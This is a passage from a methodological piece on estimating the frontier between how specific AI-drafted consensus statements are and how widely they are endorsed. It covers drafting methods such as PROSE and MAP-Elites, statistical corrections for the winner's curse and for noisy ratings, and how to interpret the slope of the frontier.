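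They chose a step on this ladder with a method called learn-then-test. They used half of the questions to find how many of the 100 answers a set had to cover for the resulting claims to reach a target accuracy with high statistical confidence, then checked that setting on the other half. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for language models, accuracy rose as the claims became less specific, and it stayed within the guaranteed range on the unseen questions. The small model scored higher than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of SimpleQA right, but only because the marking scheme accepted vaguer answers. The curve had the same shape on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries on which the model started out more accurate.

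A rewritten claim doesn't always follow from the more specific one before it. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained on these rewrites turned "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" into a claim about the year 1994, and then into the claim that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which doesn't follow from the claim about 1994. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompting doesn't guarantee that each claim will follow from the previous one.

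A more basic difference between their curve and a ladder of consensus statements is that approval can fall as claims get weaker, while accuracy on a proper ladder can't. If a specific claim is true, every weaker claim it implies is also true. But somebody who wants $15 may reject step 1 because it would allow a rise of ten cents. Approval can also rise as statements get more specific, as when the small-firm rate at step 5 rules out more cases but wins back some café owners, raising the invented endorsement figure from 55% to 66%. The shape of the factual curve therefore doesn't predict the shape of an endorsement curve. The calibration method might still carry over, since learn-then-test doesn't require accuracy to change steadily from step to step. Given ratings from enough past groups, a designer could use it to find the most specific step that reliably reaches, say, 70% endorsement.

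### Word budgets

Word limits are another way to vary the drafts. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) uses them in a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which writes several statements that together represent a population within a total word budget. Each statement represents a subgroup's views rather than consensus across the whole population, but PROSE's way of varying length would also work for a single group.

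In one test, 80 people had reviewed a drug and the slate could contain up to 160 words. Each reviewer in effect controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. PROSE starts with a predicted approval level of 5.5 out of 6 and a limit of 80 words per statement. It finds reviewers with similar views, has GPT-4o write statements for them within the limit, and predicts who would approve of each statement at that level. If the most popular statement has enough supporters for its length, PROSE adds it to the slate and removes the required number of supporters from the people it still has to represent. Otherwise it tries the next of 17 limits, which run from 80 words down to two. After the last limit, it lowers the approval level to 5 and goes through the limits again, and so on down to zero.

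Without safeguards, this procedure would favour empty statements, so Boehmer and colleagues wrote a drafting prompt that requests a "VERY HIGH" level of detail. They also set a minimum length of 10 words for statements about the drug reviews and 8 for those about a consultation on city improvements. PROSE waives the minimum at the lowest approval level, and one slate about a contraceptive pill ends with the one-word statement "Disappointing."

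The third precaution is in the scoring. They had noticed that language models rate short, generic statements too favourably, so PROSE predicts two numbers from 1 to 6, one for how far a user agrees with the statement and one for how many of the user's own details it includes. The score is

agreement − k · (6 − specificity) / 5

with k = 1 in their experiments. A generic statement with agreement 5.4 and specificity 1 scores 4.4, and a detailed one with 4.8 and 5 scores 4.6, so the detailed one wins. This is a sensible way to choose a statement, but the combined score can't serve as the endorsement axis, since part of it belongs on the other axis. Their specificity also differs from commitment. A statement can repeat every detail of somebody's bad week on a drug without ruling out any course of action.

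Generating statements under word limits is fast (PROSE took about an hour at most per dataset, including all its predictions), but the limits control length rather than specificity. When Boehmer and colleagues removed the limits for comparison, one statement of about 100 words described the pill as "a mixed bag of extremes" and gave no advice on whether to take it. A ten-word statement from the limited version describes it as "misery in a pill" and advises against it. GPT-4o also tended to write less than the limit allowed, so asking for 80 words doesn't reliably produce a statement near that length.

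Short statements can also crowd out long ones. A long statement often just misses the required support at a high approval level. PROSE then moves to shorter limits and accepts a short statement that suits some of the same people. By the time the approval level drops far enough for the long statement, PROSE has already removed those supporters. Anyone using word limits to draw a frontier should therefore keep every draft at every length, not only the ones PROSE accepts.

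### The best statement in each band

Search can look for popular statements at each level of commitment directly. Quality-diversity methods aim for a varied collection of good solutions instead of a single winner, and the best-known one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune developed for problems such as robot design. It might look for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. For consensus statements, the loop would be:

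1. Divide the commitment scale into bands, for example half a bit wide.
2. Generate some initial drafts, score each for commitment and endorsement, and keep the best-endorsed draft in each band.
3. Pick one of the kept statements at random and have a language model rewrite it.
4. Score the rewrite on both measures.
5. If the rewrite's band is empty, or the rewrite has higher endorsement than the statement there, store the rewrite in that band. Otherwise discard it.
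6. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The loop keeps the best statement in each band, even when a statement in another band dominates it. Dominated statements can be removed at the end to leave the frontier, but until then they are useful because they can lead to better ones. A clumsy $20 proposal with 41% support might need only a phase-in clause to become popular. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together found better solutions in each cell than searching them one at a time.

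Bradley and colleagues adapted the method to text, using language models to rewrite and score texts that included short opinion pieces about eating vegetables. Over 2,000 iterations, it filled the range from negative to positive opinions with better texts than any of the simpler methods. A search that kept only the highest-quality texts did no better than sampling repeatedly from a fixed prompt, which suggests that optimising harder for approval may not fill in the frontier by itself.

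Human judges scored the evolved collections only slightly higher than those from the fixed prompt, at 0.772 against 0.767 for quality and variety combined. The judges were co-authors and colleagues who didn't know which method had produced which text. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search was exploiting its scoring model, because the model's ratings stopped tracking human ratings at the very top of the scale.

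For consensus statements, errors in the commitment score would be at least as harmful. Suppose the scorer wrongly rates a vague statement as specific and places it in a high band. Vague statements may be popular, so this one could beat every specific statement in the band, and the search would then keep rewriting it. Human readers should check the winner and many of the runners-up in every band before anyone plots them.

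Having people score every candidate would take too many ratings. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, notes that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations, and a group of five rating 2,000 rewrites would have to give 10,000 ratings. So in practice a reward model has to guide the search, and people then rate the statements it finds. A band that stays empty is hard to interpret, because there may be no such statement or the search may have missed it.

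### Statements from participants

On Pol.is, participants write the candidate statements themselves. This brings in positions that a model might never draft, in the participants' own words. The votes also come from people instead of a reward model.

But participants write to express their own views, and few try to draft something their opponents could endorse. Nobody controls how specific the statements are, and most are short. The votes can also be sparse. Boehmer and colleagues found that only 51 of the 2,031 users in a Pol.is consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, had cast at least five votes for and five against other people's comments. With so few votes per person, a statement's agreement rate depends heavily on who happened to see it.

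Participants' statements are probably most useful as starting points. A drafter can build a ladder from a popular but vague comment, or put a detailed one into the first round of a MAP-Elites search. This also makes the candidates less dependent on the positions the model tends to produce.

### The drafts that nobody rated

Generating a good range of drafts doesn't help if people never rate the specific ones. In most existing data, a reward model selected the drafts that people saw. Bakker and colleagues generated 16 candidates from each of three sets of opinions. They showed participants the two from each set with the highest predicted welfare, so people rated 6 of 48. The Habermas Machine narrows 64 drafts to four finalists.

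This pre-selection cuts off the lower part of the cloud of dots, and it can also remove parts of the frontier. Suppose a perfect reward model keeps only the four most popular of the eight invented statements. People then rate A, B, D and E but never see G, the best statement available to a group that needs a commitment of 0.80. Selection also makes the trade-off look milder, because the specific statements that pass the filter are unusually popular. A straight line through all eight statements falls by about 7 points for each tenth of commitment, while a line through the selected four falls by about 4.

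An imperfect reward model makes this harder to correct. If it scores specific statements too low, they will be missing from the candidates even when people would have liked them, and the ratings won't show the mistake. The eight sets of Habermas Machine statements that Dong and colleagues assembled, with about 70 statements per topic, probably have the same gap. They also combine statements written for different groups, so no single group rated a whole set.

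Some unselected drafts exist. Bakker and colleagues had no reward model in their first round of training, so participants rated whatever the model wrote, although the drafts came from a cruder version of the model. Tessler and colleagues ran comparisons with parts of the Habermas Machine switched off. The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* describes one such session on compulsory voting, where the winning revised statement came from the version without a simulated election. The competing revisions were very similar, so that win is weak evidence about the effect of selection, but ratings like these are the natural place to look for what selection removes.

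In new studies, raters should see a random sample of the rejected drafts. A group could rate its four finalists plus two rejected drafts, in random order and without labels. Six statements is manageable, since Bakker and colleagues had participants rate six statements twice. The rejected drafts don't have to be eligible to win, so including them would only take the group a little more time.

Drawing those two drafts at random from all the rejected ones would mostly add vague statements. If 2% of drafts are specific, 200 random draws across 100 groups would contain about four specific ones. A better method is to sort the rejected drafts into commitment bands, using a rough automatic score, and then draw from each band equally often. The researchers should record each draft's chance of selection so they can correct for the uneven sampling later. For example, a draft with a one-in-20 chance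 of reaching the raters counts as 20 drafts in any estimate about the whole pool.

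## Estimating the frontier from noisy ratings

Once people have rated a pool of drafts, finding its frontier takes two steps. Sort the statements by commitment, most specific first, and put the more popular one first where two tie. Then go down the list and keep each statement whose endorsement is higher than that of every statement before it. For the eight minimum-wage statements, the sweep goes like this:

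| Statement | Commitment | Endorsement | Highest so far | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.85 | 0.52 | – | yes |
| H | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.52 | no |
| E | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.52 | yes |
| F | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.70 | no |
| D | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.70 | yes |
| C | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.78 | no |
| B | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.78 | yes |
| A | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.86 | yes |

The sweep works because only a statement that is at least as specific can dominate another, and any such statement comes earlier in the list. On a plot, the result is a staircase. With c_i and e_i as the commitment and endorsement of statement i, its height at a required commitment c is

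φ(c) = max { e_i : c_i ≥ c }

Economists use the same staircase to compare firms and call it the free disposal hull. *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation* (Cazals, Florens and Simar, 2000) traces it to work by Deprins, Simar and Tulkens in 1984. Free disposal is the assumption that anyone who can reach a point can also reach every worse one. It holds here because a group that requires a commitment of at least 0.40 can always accept a statement with 0.50.

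A related method, data envelopment analysis, joins the outer corners with straight lines. That makes sense for firms that can mix two production methods, but statements A and D can't be mixed in the same way. The method would wrongly drop B from the frontier, as a weighted sum does.

### Why the raw frontier is too high

The eight invented scores were exact, but real endorsement scores usually come from a sample of raters. If 80% of a population would agree with a statement and 30 people rate it, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073. Now suppose a pool contains 20 statements, all with true endorsement of 0.80. The highest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the apparent winner will score about 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.073 = 0.94. (The exact binomial figure is 0.92, because a share can't exceed 1.)

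A reward model's prediction for its chosen draft is too high for the same reason. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the problem affects decisions in general, even when each estimate is unbiased. A short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) compares the apparent winner with the truly best statement. The winner's measured score is at least as high as the best statement's, and its true score is no higher than the best statement's. The winner's error is therefore at least as large as the best statement's error, which averages zero.

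The bias is largest when the statements are equally good, and it shrinks slowly as their true values move apart. With three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard errors. It falls to 0.54 when their true values are one standard error apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures, the last two of which replace much lower ones in the original paper (0.22 and 0.05).

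Noise also changes the frontier's shape. The height at each point is the highest score among statements at least that specific. That is the whole pool at the vague end, but may be only one statement at the specific end. With 20 equally popular statements, the expected height is 0.80 at the most specific one, 0.88 after five, 0.91 after ten and 0.94 after all 20. The true frontier is a single point, because the most specific statement dominates the rest. If no two scores tie, the sweep still keeps 3.6 statements on average, so the plot would show a trade-off between endorsement and specificity that doesn't exist.

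Engineers who optimise noisy systems for two goals have the same problem. *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation* (2021) compares the apparent frontier of a standard test problem with the true average performance of its solutions, and finds that some are clearly dominated. In *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011), simulations at higher noise levels produced frontiers that looked reasonable but did not reappear when the researchers remeasured the same solutions.

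If the same people rate every statement, the ratings share some error, because a panel may be generally lenient or strict. Shared error doesn't affect which statement scores highest. If it makes up 30% of the error variance, the best of 20 statements scores about 11 points too high instead of 14. But a lenient panel raises the whole estimated frontier, and you can't detect that by having the same panel rate more statements.

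If the statements are meant only for a group of five and all five rate them, the ratings cover the whole population. The remaining error is that members might answer differently on another day.

### Choosing with half the raters

The simplest correction is to choose the frontier with half the raters and score it with the other half. In the example, the statement that 15 people rate highest of the 20 gets the correct average score, 0.80, from the other 15. The halves must contain different people, because a rater who was unusually kind to a statement in one half would probably be kind to it in the other.

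The second half's scores may show that one chosen statement dominates another. Even then, it is better to plot all the chosen statements with their new scores, because sweeping again and dropping the dominated one would bring back some of the bias.

Splitting leaves only 15 raters to choose the best statement, and they will miss it more often than 30 would. The split frontier is therefore somewhat too low on average, while the raw one is too high, and the true frontier of the pool usually lies between them. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the ratings. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives a method that avoids splitting. It corrects the winner's confidence interval for close competitors, and the correction shrinks as the winner's lead grows.

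### Shrinking the scores

Where each statement has few raters, a hierarchical model makes better use of them. It treats the statements' true scores as draws from a common distribution and pulls each measured score towards the average:

adjusted score = m + w · (e_i − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here m is the average endorsement, s is the standard error of one score, and τ is the standard deviation of the true scores. The variance of the measured scores minus s² gives an estimate of τ². If the 20 statements are equally popular, this estimate and w are both near zero, and the 0.94 shrinks to about 0.80. If τ is 0.05, w is 0.32 and the 0.94 becomes 0.84. In a pool as varied as the eight minimum-wage statements, where τ is 0.23, w is about 0.9 and the scores hardly change.

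James and Stein showed in 1961 that shrinking a set of averages gives a lower total squared error than using them unchanged. Efron and Morris, in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, applied the idea to problems such as predicting baseball players' batting averages, and more than halved the error. Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of adjustment for the optimizer's curse. The adjustment already accounts for the part of a high rating that is luck, so picking the highest adjusted scores adds no further bias. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) describes how to make this adjustment without assuming a shape for the distribution of true scores.

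When estimating a frontier, each score should shrink towards the endorsement that a regression predicts at its level of commitment, rather than towards one average for the whole pool. Shrinking towards the pool's average of 63% would raise G's 52%, even though specific statements in that pool are generally less popular. The method needs enough statements to estimate the regression and τ, perhaps 20 or more.

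### Estimating a good statement instead of the best

A maximum depends on one score, so another option is to estimate something less extreme. Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, can fit a curve that about 90% of statements fall below. It penalises a statement above the curve nine times as much as one equally far below. In the example of 20 equal statements, the curve would be at about 0.89, which is still too high, but it would stay there with 200 statements, whereas the maximum would keep rising.

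Quantile regression uses statements near a given level of specificity, but an organiser usually cares about all statements that are at least that specific. *Partial frontiers are not quantiles* (2022) describes a version that uses all of them, the order-α frontier, which leaves a fixed share of those statements above it. As that share falls to zero, the frontier becomes the free disposal hull.

Cazals and colleagues use an average instead of a quantile. Their order-m frontier is the expected result of drawing m statements at random, with replacement, from those that are specific enough, and keeping the most popular:

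φ_m(c) = E[ max(e_1, …, e_m) | commitment ≥ c ]

For a required commitment of 0.40, five of the eight statements qualify, with endorsements of 0.78, 0.70, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.18. The raw frontier is 0.78, while the order-m frontier is 0.69 for m = 3 and 0.77 for m = 10. If a lucky sample raised D's endorsement by ten points, the raw frontier would rise by ten points but the order-3 frontier by only five.

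Cazals and colleagues tested the method on about 10,000 French post offices, comparing labour costs with the volume of mail. With m = 30, 27% of the offices did better than the frontier, and with m = 50 about 10% did. They suggest trying several values of m. The order-m frontier is useful in practice because it estimates how well a group would do if it could consider m suitable drafts. It does not remove the rating noise, though. For the 20 equal statements with m = 5, it is about 0.88.

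*Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* (Daouia, Florens and Simar, 2010) provides confidence bands for the free disposal hull. Like most methods of its kind, the hull assumes that every measured point is attainable. It therefore suits data with hundreds of raters per statement, where the main uncertainty is which statements are in the pool.

### Separating noise from shortfall

Stochastic frontier analysis models the noise explicitly. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, developed it for firms. For consensus statements, their equation becomes

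e_i = f(c_i; β) + v_i + u_i, with u_i ≤ 0

The function f is the frontier, and β holds its parameters, such as an intercept and a slope. The term v_i is rating noise, normally distributed around zero. The term u_i is the statement's shortfall, or how far its true endorsement is below the best attainable at its level of commitment. Only noise can put a statement's measured endorsement above the frontier.

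The model separates noise from shortfall by the shapes of their distributions. Noise scatters scores equally in both directions, while shortfall only lowers them, so more shortfall makes the scatter around the fitted curve more lopsided. Aigner and colleagues assume that u_i follows half of a normal curve with scale σ_u, which makes the average shortfall 0.80 σ_u. They estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed scores most probable.

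Skewness is hard to measure in small samples. In one simulation with 50 observations and more noise than shortfall, the true σ_u² was 0.41 but the average estimate was 0.12. The method attributed most of the shortfall to noise and so placed the frontier at 0.55 instead of 1.0. Doubling the sample size made no visible difference.

Aigner and colleagues had to estimate the noise because a firm reports only one output, but a statement's noise follows from its number of raters. An analyst can therefore set the variance of v_i to e_i(1 − e_i)/n and estimate only the shortfall. The model is then a good choice for pools of 50 or more statements and a frontier that is plausibly smooth. It is less informative about individual statements. Schmidt and Sickles (1984), in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, point out that adding more firms never shows how much of one firm's gap is bad luck. Likewise,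 only more raters can show whether F is an unpopular proposal or had an unlucky sample.

### Errors in commitment

These corrections all deal with endorsement, but errors in commitment also create false frontier points. The same errors can put a vague statement in the wrong band of a MAP-Elites search. If a panel mistakenly gives C a commitment of 0.70 instead of 0.35, C joins the frontier between E and G. If it gives B a commitment of 0.55, B stays on the frontier but wrongly removes D from it.

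Specificity measured in bits is least stable for the most specific statements. A statement that permits 3 of 60 cases scores 4.32 bits. If a slight shift in readers' answers moves one case across the cut-off, the statement permits 2 or 4 cases and scores 4.91 or 3.91 bits. For a statement that permits 40 cases, losing one raises the score by only 0.04 bits.

A statement is more likely to land on the estimated frontier if noise raised its endorsement or specificity score, so correcting one score leaves the bias in the other. Anyone who splits the raters should also split the commitment readers, using the first half of each panel to choose statements and the second half to score them. Splitting the list of cases as well guards against choosing a statement that happens to rule out many of the cases in one particular list.

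### Uncertainty bands

A frontier based on 30 raters and 20 statements would differ with other raters or other statements, so its uncertainty band should reflect both. The method in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) starts with a table of ratings that has a row for each rater and a column for each statement. It draws rows at random with replacement, keeping the number of rows the same, then does the same for columns. The new sample consists of the ratings where the drawn rows and columns meet. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, if a rater is drawn twice and a statement three times, that rater's rating of that statement counts six times.

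An analyst can run the sweep on each new table and record the frontier's height at fixed levels of commitment, such as 0.1 and 0.2. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 90% of heights at each level form the band. Splitting the raters first and resampling within each half avoids reproducing the upward bias, because copies of one person never appear in both halves. The bands are approximate, since McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for this kind of table.

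Resampling also shows where a frontier depends on a single statement. G is the only one of the eight statements with a commitment of at least 0.85, and the 34% of resamples that leave it out contribute nothing to the band in that range. Resampling can't add statements that nobody drafted, so the band doesn't include uncertainty about them.

The same rounds also show which statements are reliably on the frontier. *NOSTRA* (2025), a method for engineering design, simulates many frontiers and records how often each design is on them. With 30 separate raters for each statement, E would outscore D and push it off the frontier about 24% of the time, even though D is eight points more popular.

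### Pools of different sizes

A larger pool of drafts has a higher frontier even when the ratings have no noise. Suppose that, at some level of commitment, a generator's drafts have an average true endorsement of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of ten drafts will average 0.75, and the best of 100 will average 0.85. The group gets a more popular statement from the larger pool, but the ten-point gain comes from drafting more and does not show that one generator is better than another.

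Two generators therefore need pools of equal size, with the same number of raters per statement so that the noise is equal too. If one produced 100 drafts and the other 20, an evaluator can draw 20 at random from the larger pool, run the sweep, repeat this many times and average the frontiers. *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends a similar calculation for machine-learning experiments, where a team that tries more settings will report a better top result. It doesn't extrapolate beyond the number of settings tried, and frontier estimates likewise shouldn't extrapolate beyond the number of drafts in the pool.

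The order-m frontier doesn't replace this comparison, because it draws m statements only from those that are already specific enough. It therefore treats a generator that rarely writes specific statements the same as one that writes them half the time. Drawing from the whole pool preserves the difference in how often they do.

Comparing generators with equal pool sizes can be unfair if one costs much more per draft. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares them at equal budgets. If the budget buys 100 drafts from a cheap generator or 20 from an expensive one, and both have a standard deviation of 0.10, the expensive generator's average draft must be 6.4 points more popular to break even.

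### Hypervolume

Researchers often summarise a frontier with one number, its hypervolume. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2021) credits the measure to Zitzler and Thiele in 1998. With two axes it is an area, the part of the plot that lies under the staircase and above and to the right of a chosen reference point. From the reference point (0, 0), the eight statements give

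0.05 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.52 = 0.623

Each term is the width of a step times its height. If the required commitment were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best available endorsement would average 62.3%, counting zero where no statement is specific enough. Adding the ninth statement, N, raises the area to 0.651. Removing A lowers the area by only 0.004, while removing G lowers it by 0.077, so bland statements add little to it.

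*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) notes that if one set of statements dominates another, its hypervolume is always higher. A higher hypervolume doesn't imply dominance, however. A pool containing a single statement with commitment 0.89 and endorsement 0.70 also has a hypervolume of 0.623, but it offers nothing to a group that needs 80% approval, while the original pool offers A and B.

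The reference point can also change a ranking. An organiser who has no use for statements with less than majority support might set it at (0, 0.5). The eight statements then score 0.198 and the single statement 0.178, instead of tying. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule that sets the point slightly below the worst values on the frontier, but under that rule a new statement can change every pool's score. It is better to fix the point at (0, 0) in advance and publish the frontier alongside the score. Converting commitment to bits also changes the hypervolume, because it changes the widths of the steps.

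### How many raters and statements

To tell D from E, a study has to detect a gap of eight points. For that gap to be two standard errors wide, with separate raters for each statement, each needs

n = 4 × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.08² ≈ 240

If the same people rate both statements and a fifth of them rate the two differently, about 120 raters are enough. Adding raters alone is an inefficient way to reduce selection bias. In the example of 20 equal statements, reducing the 14-point error to two points this way would take about 1,400 raters per statement.

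The number of statements a study needs depends on how close to the best it needs to come. With 22 drafts in a commitment band, there is a 90% chance that at least one is in the top tenth of what the generator can write for that band. Five bands would then need 110 statements, or 26,400 ratings at 240 per statement.

Two rounds require far fewer ratings. In the first, 30 people rate each of the 110 statements, for 3,300 ratings, and the three most popular in each band advance to the second. This is accurate enough for a first cut. If true endorsement within a band has a standard deviation of ten points, the first-round leader's true endorsement will average about 15 points above the band's mean, compared with 19 for the true best. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) uses a more cautious rule, dropping a statement only if another beats it on both axes by more than their margins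 of error.

In the second round, 240 new people rate all 15 finalists, which adds 3,600 ratings. Ratings from 120 of them are used to choose the frontier, and ratings from the other 120 are used to score it, with a standard error of about four points per statement. At 15 ratings per person, the whole study needs 460 raters, plus a separate panel to assess the statements for commitment.

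## Estimating the slope

The slope, or change in endorsement per unit of commitment, differs from step to step along the frontier of the eight minimum-wage statements:

| Step | Commitment gained | Endorsement lost | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| B to D | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| D to E | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| E to G | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.90 |

From A to G, endorsement falls by 42 points while commitment rises by 0.80, so the end-to-end slope is also −0.53. That average is useful for comparing two frontiers, but it would mislead a group that already has E and is considering G, because endorsement falls by 0.90 per unit of commitment between those two.

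A straight line fitted through all eight statements has a slope of −0.71. It is steeper than the frontier because F and H, which are specific and unpopular, pull down its right-hand end. Removing H would change the line's slope to −0.53 but leave the frontier unchanged, because H isn't on it. The line describes how approval varies with commitment among the drafts that were written, while the frontier describes what a group can get by picking the best of them. The line can also be too flat, for instance when a pool contains many badly worded vague statements. A correlation across all of a study's statements is the easiest figure to compute, but it too describes the whole pool rather than the frontier.

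If commitment is measured in bits, the slope is how many points of approval a statement loses each time it halves the cases it permits.

### Weights and floors

A slope can also describe how much endorsement an organiser is willing to give up for more commitment. An organiser who will give up at most half a point of endorsement for each 0.01 of commitment should pick the statement with the highest value of endorsement + 0.5 × commitment. As the weight on commitment rises from zero, the choice is A up to 0.36, D up to 0.53, E up to 0.90, and G after that.

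B never has the highest weighted score because it lies slightly below the straight line from A to D. At B's level of commitment, that line is at an endorsement of 0.869, while B is at 0.86. Statements with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and maximising the score means moving that line outwards until it touches only one last statement. That statement is always at an outer corner, and B is in a shallow dent between two corners. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) calls the corners "supported" points, the standard term, and notes that weighted sums generally find only those.

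The dent is one point deep, but it causes a large jump in approval. Raising the weight from 0.35 to 0.36 lowers the group's approval from 94% to 78%, and no weight gives an approval rate in between.

Setting a minimum level of commitment does select B if the floor is above 0.05 and no higher than 0.25, because A no longer qualifies and B is the most popular statement left. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) explain in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* that, in general, every point on a frontier is the best choice under a floor set at that point's own score, whereas weights are sure to reach every point only if the frontier has no dents. However, a floor can be too high for any statement to meet, as 0.90 is here.

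De Weer and colleagues prefer the Pascoletti-Serafini method, which avoids this problem. The organiser sets a target on each axis and relaxes both together until a statement meets them. Suppose the targets are a commitment of 0.30 and an endorsement of 90%, and each step lowers them by 0.01 and one percentage point. B is the first statement to qualify, after five steps. If the targets are instead 0.90 and 80%, which no statement comes near, E is the first to qualify, after 25 steps.

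Weights are also hard to interpret. The dispatch software at Just Eat Takeaway, a delivery company, accepts only weights or a strict order of priorities. Ceyhan tested a chat interface for this software. On one set of 449 orders, raising the weight on delivery delay from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the total delay from 288 minutes to 285, but raised the couriers' travel time to pickups from 633 minutes to 668. These effects would be hard to guess from the weights. A floor such as "settle at least this much" is easier for a group to discuss.

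The same limitation applies to training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) points out that training a language model for several goals with a fixed weighted sum of rewards misses the parts of the frontier that curve inward. A drafting model trained on endorsement plus a fixed bonus for specificity may therefore never learn to write statements like B.

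A group can't decide from these estimates alone how much approval to give up. Moving from E to G lowers approval by 18 points, which is too much for a group whose rules require a two-thirds majority but perhaps acceptable for one that needs a bare majority and a definite formula. Where the frontier gets steep depends partly on the units of commitment, so steepness alone may not be a good reason to stop there. The slope also measures how much support is lost but not who withdraws it, and it matters whether the 18 points are spread across the whole group or all come from the café owners.

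### Pooling topics

Estimating the slope from real data takes more statements than one topic usually provides, but pooling topics can reverse the slope's sign. Suppose two statements about litter have commitments of 0.6 and 0.8 and endorsements of 90% and 80%, and two about asylum have commitments of 0.2 and 0.4 and endorsements of 60% and 50%. Within each topic the slope is −0.5. A line fitted through all four statements has a slope of +0.5, because litter is easier to agree on and its drafts happen to be more specific.

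Subtracting each topic's average from both scores before fitting the line recovers the slope of −0.5. This isn't enough if the commitment scale is stretched differently on each topic, which is likely when each topic has its own list of cases. Dong and colleagues used ranks within each question, which also avoids that problem but gives a slope per rank instead of per unit of commitment.

Differences between groups can bias the slope in the same way as differences between topics. If each statement is rated only by the group it was written for, a group that agreed from the start may get a statement that is both specific and popular, which makes the trade-off look too mild. Where members rated several statements, comparing statements within each group is better. The uncertainty calculation should also account for the grouping. Dong and colleagues resampled whole deliberation rounds because everyone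 in a round rated the same statement and their errors were correlated.

### Length and tone

Specific statements tend to be longer, and raters may like length for its own sake. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared generated texts that were meant to differ in quality, and the better text was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. Statistical adjustment can't separate two features that nearly always occur together. The researchers therefore generated new versions that reversed which text was longer, and had returning annotators judge the pairs again. Even so, they warn that the comparison doesn't isolate a bias towards length, since a longer text may contain more useful analysis.

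Where length and commitment overlap less, a regression can include the word count and a rating of tone alongside commitment. Controlling for everything at once with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a whole text, does not work. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. An embedding detailed enough to capture tone also captures the feature under study, so it predicts almost perfectly which texts have that feature. The analyst then has no vague and specific statements to compare that are otherwise alike.

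*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) proves a limit on how many comparable texts remain. If the best possible classifier working from the embedding mislabels a share R of the texts, at most R/α of them have a predicted chance of being specific between α and 1 − α. With an error rate of 2% and α = 0.1, that is at most a fifth of the statements. The paper's remedy is to remove the words that define the feature, such as "loved" and "hated" in product reviews, before computing the embedding. This is harder for commitment, because an analyst could mask figures and dates but would miss phrases like "with no exceptions", which contains neither and rules out a great deal. Controlling for a short list of named features is probably safer.

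### Errors in the commitment score

Random error in endorsement scatters the points but doesn't tilt the fitted line on average, while random error in commitment flattens it. Some moderately specific statements with middling endorsement get very high or very low commitment scores by mistake, which pulls the average endorsement at both ends of the plot toward the middle.

If the errors are unrelated to approval, the correlation shrinks in a simple way:

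observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between the measure and the real quantity

Dong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between simulated and human ambiguity scores, and the human scores also contain some error. If a measure correlates 0.48 with the real quantity, a true correlation of −0.30 appears as about −0.14.

The slope can shrink more than the correlation. If the error only adds noise to a correctly scaled score, it multiplies the slope by 0.48², or 0.23, which turns −0.53 into −0.12. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives a milder example with simulated scores of how specific students' goals were. Random error reduced a true slope of 0.50 to 0.29, while scoring every goal one point too high left the estimate at 0.49.

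A flat line through noisy commitment scores is weak evidence that specificity doesn't reduce endorsement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.30, a study needs about 85 statements, but it needs about 375 if noise has shrunk the correlation to −0.14. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.48 corrects for the shrinkage but roughly doubles the margin of error, so with 100 statements, −0.14 ± 0.20 becomes about −0.30 ± 0.41.

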